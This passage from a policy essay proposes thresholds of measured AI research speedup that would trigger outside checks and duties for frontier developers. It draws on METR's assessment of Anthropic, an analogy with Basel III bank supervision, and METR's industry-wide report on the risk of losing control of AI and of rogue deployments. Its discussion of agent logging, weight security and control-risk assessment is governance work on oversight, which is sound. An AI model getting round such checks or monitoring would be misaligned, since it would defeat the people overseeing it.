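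Starting the check at a measured speedup of 1.7, while still requiring 2 for confirmation, would catch the developer at 2.2 in 71 percent of cases but raise the chance of wrongly imposing duties to about 6 percent. With five developers at 1.5 and quarterly measurements, lowering the starting line from 2 to 1.7 would also increase unnecessary checks from about one a year to about five.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of the cost. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, not counting the time of Anthropic's employees. Five such checks would take less than three person-years, which is little money for this industry. Finding the people may be harder. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has described a struggle to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit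 evaluating frontier AI systems?*

The check also takes time, and in eleven weeks a company at 2x makes about five baseline months of progress. The company should therefore have to take steps that are easy to carry out and reverse as soon as the check begins, such as keeping full records of what its AI agents do and tightening access to model weights.

A second developer crossing the threshold is good evidence of a wider acceleration only if the same measurement error didn't cause both crossings. If five developers each had a true speedup of 1.5 and their measurement errors were independent, two or more would cross the first threshold by chance about 2 percent of the time. If the index also overstated every speedup by 0.3, that would happen 37 percent of the time. The outside checks therefore have to use evidence beyond the index that showed the first crossing.

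The threshold for frontier pace is lower, at 1.5, because pace takes time to measure, and by the time it rises, society has already lost some of its time to prepare. This threshold also catches cases that checks on individual developers miss, such as a rapid rise caused mostly by new computing power. The measures for all developers could include the limits on capability growth that Hinton and his co-authors propose, and ways to verify that competitors keep to them. Fist and colleagues prefer incentives for companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

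In November 2026, this design would have required an outside check of Anthropic and probably moved it into the second stage, if METR's "around twice" was enough. It would not have imposed measures on all developers, because nobody had confirmed a second company's speedup and the estimate of 1.4 was below the threshold for frontier pace.

The design needs a rule for ending the duties. A developer whose true speedup stayed at exactly 2 would measure below 2 half the time, so its duties could begin and end repeatedly. If the duties ended only when the measured speedup fell below 1.6, the same developer would still measure that low about 9 percent of the time. The design also lacks a test for concentration of power. A leader at 1.8x could pull away from rivals at 1x for years, and if the leader had also set the frontier's old pace, it would trigger only the stage that applies to everybody. A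 government worried about this would need a further rule based on the size of the lead.

### Bank supervision as a precedent

Bank regulators already combine requirements for individual banks with requirements for the whole system. Under Basel III, the international capital standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, each bank must have core capital equal to at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Supervisors can demand more from a bank with unusual risks, and the largest global banks face a surcharge because their failure would do the most damage. National authorities can also impose a countercyclical buffer, usually between 0 and 2.5 percent, on all banks when lending across the economy grows dangerously fast. Even a cautious bank must hold the buffer, since a crash caused by other banks' lending could still hurt it.

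The surcharge resembles a stricter duty for the leading developer, and the buffer resembles measures triggered by frontier pace. Supervisors don't excuse a weak bank when the average bank is sound, which is a good reason not to base a fast AI developer's obligations on an average across developers.

An AI rule should tighten quickly and relax slowly, unlike the countercyclical capital buffer for banks. Authorities normally give banks up to a year's notice before raising the buffer, but cuts take effect at once so that banks can keep lending in a crisis. At a 2x speedup, a year's notice would allow two years of AI progress at the baseline rate.

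Banks also report their capital under common accounting rules, whereas AI companies have no common measure of speedup. Bank supervisors have many more people, too. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded METR team to the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of practice. He thinks that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and that Anthropic should add evaluators as its models improve. Six people could probably check the company's research speed, since METR did that with fewer, but they couldn't also watch everything the company does.

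### METR's plan for an industry-wide assessment

An assessor that studies each company and combines the results could supply much of the evidence for these stages. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, rather than model by model, and to combine the assessments into regular public reports on the industry.

The *Frontier Risk Report* was the first trial. Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one on the industry. The companies could withhold their confidential information but could not veto the public report. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

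This arrangement avoids the main weakness of an average, because the assessor sees each company's figures before combining them. But the public report gave a judgement about rogue deployments across the industry, without a speedup for each developer, and it wasn't designed to trigger duties. METR's reluctance to compare companies would also make it hard for readers to identify one with a large speedup. METR could keep the public version general and give the individual speedups to a regulator, if the companies agreed or the law required it.

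For that purpose, the assessment would have to include more companies and stop letting them leave silently. The pilot left out xAI and every Chinese developer. An American law could require xAI to take part, but covering Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek would need an agreement with China or a rougher estimate based on their public models.
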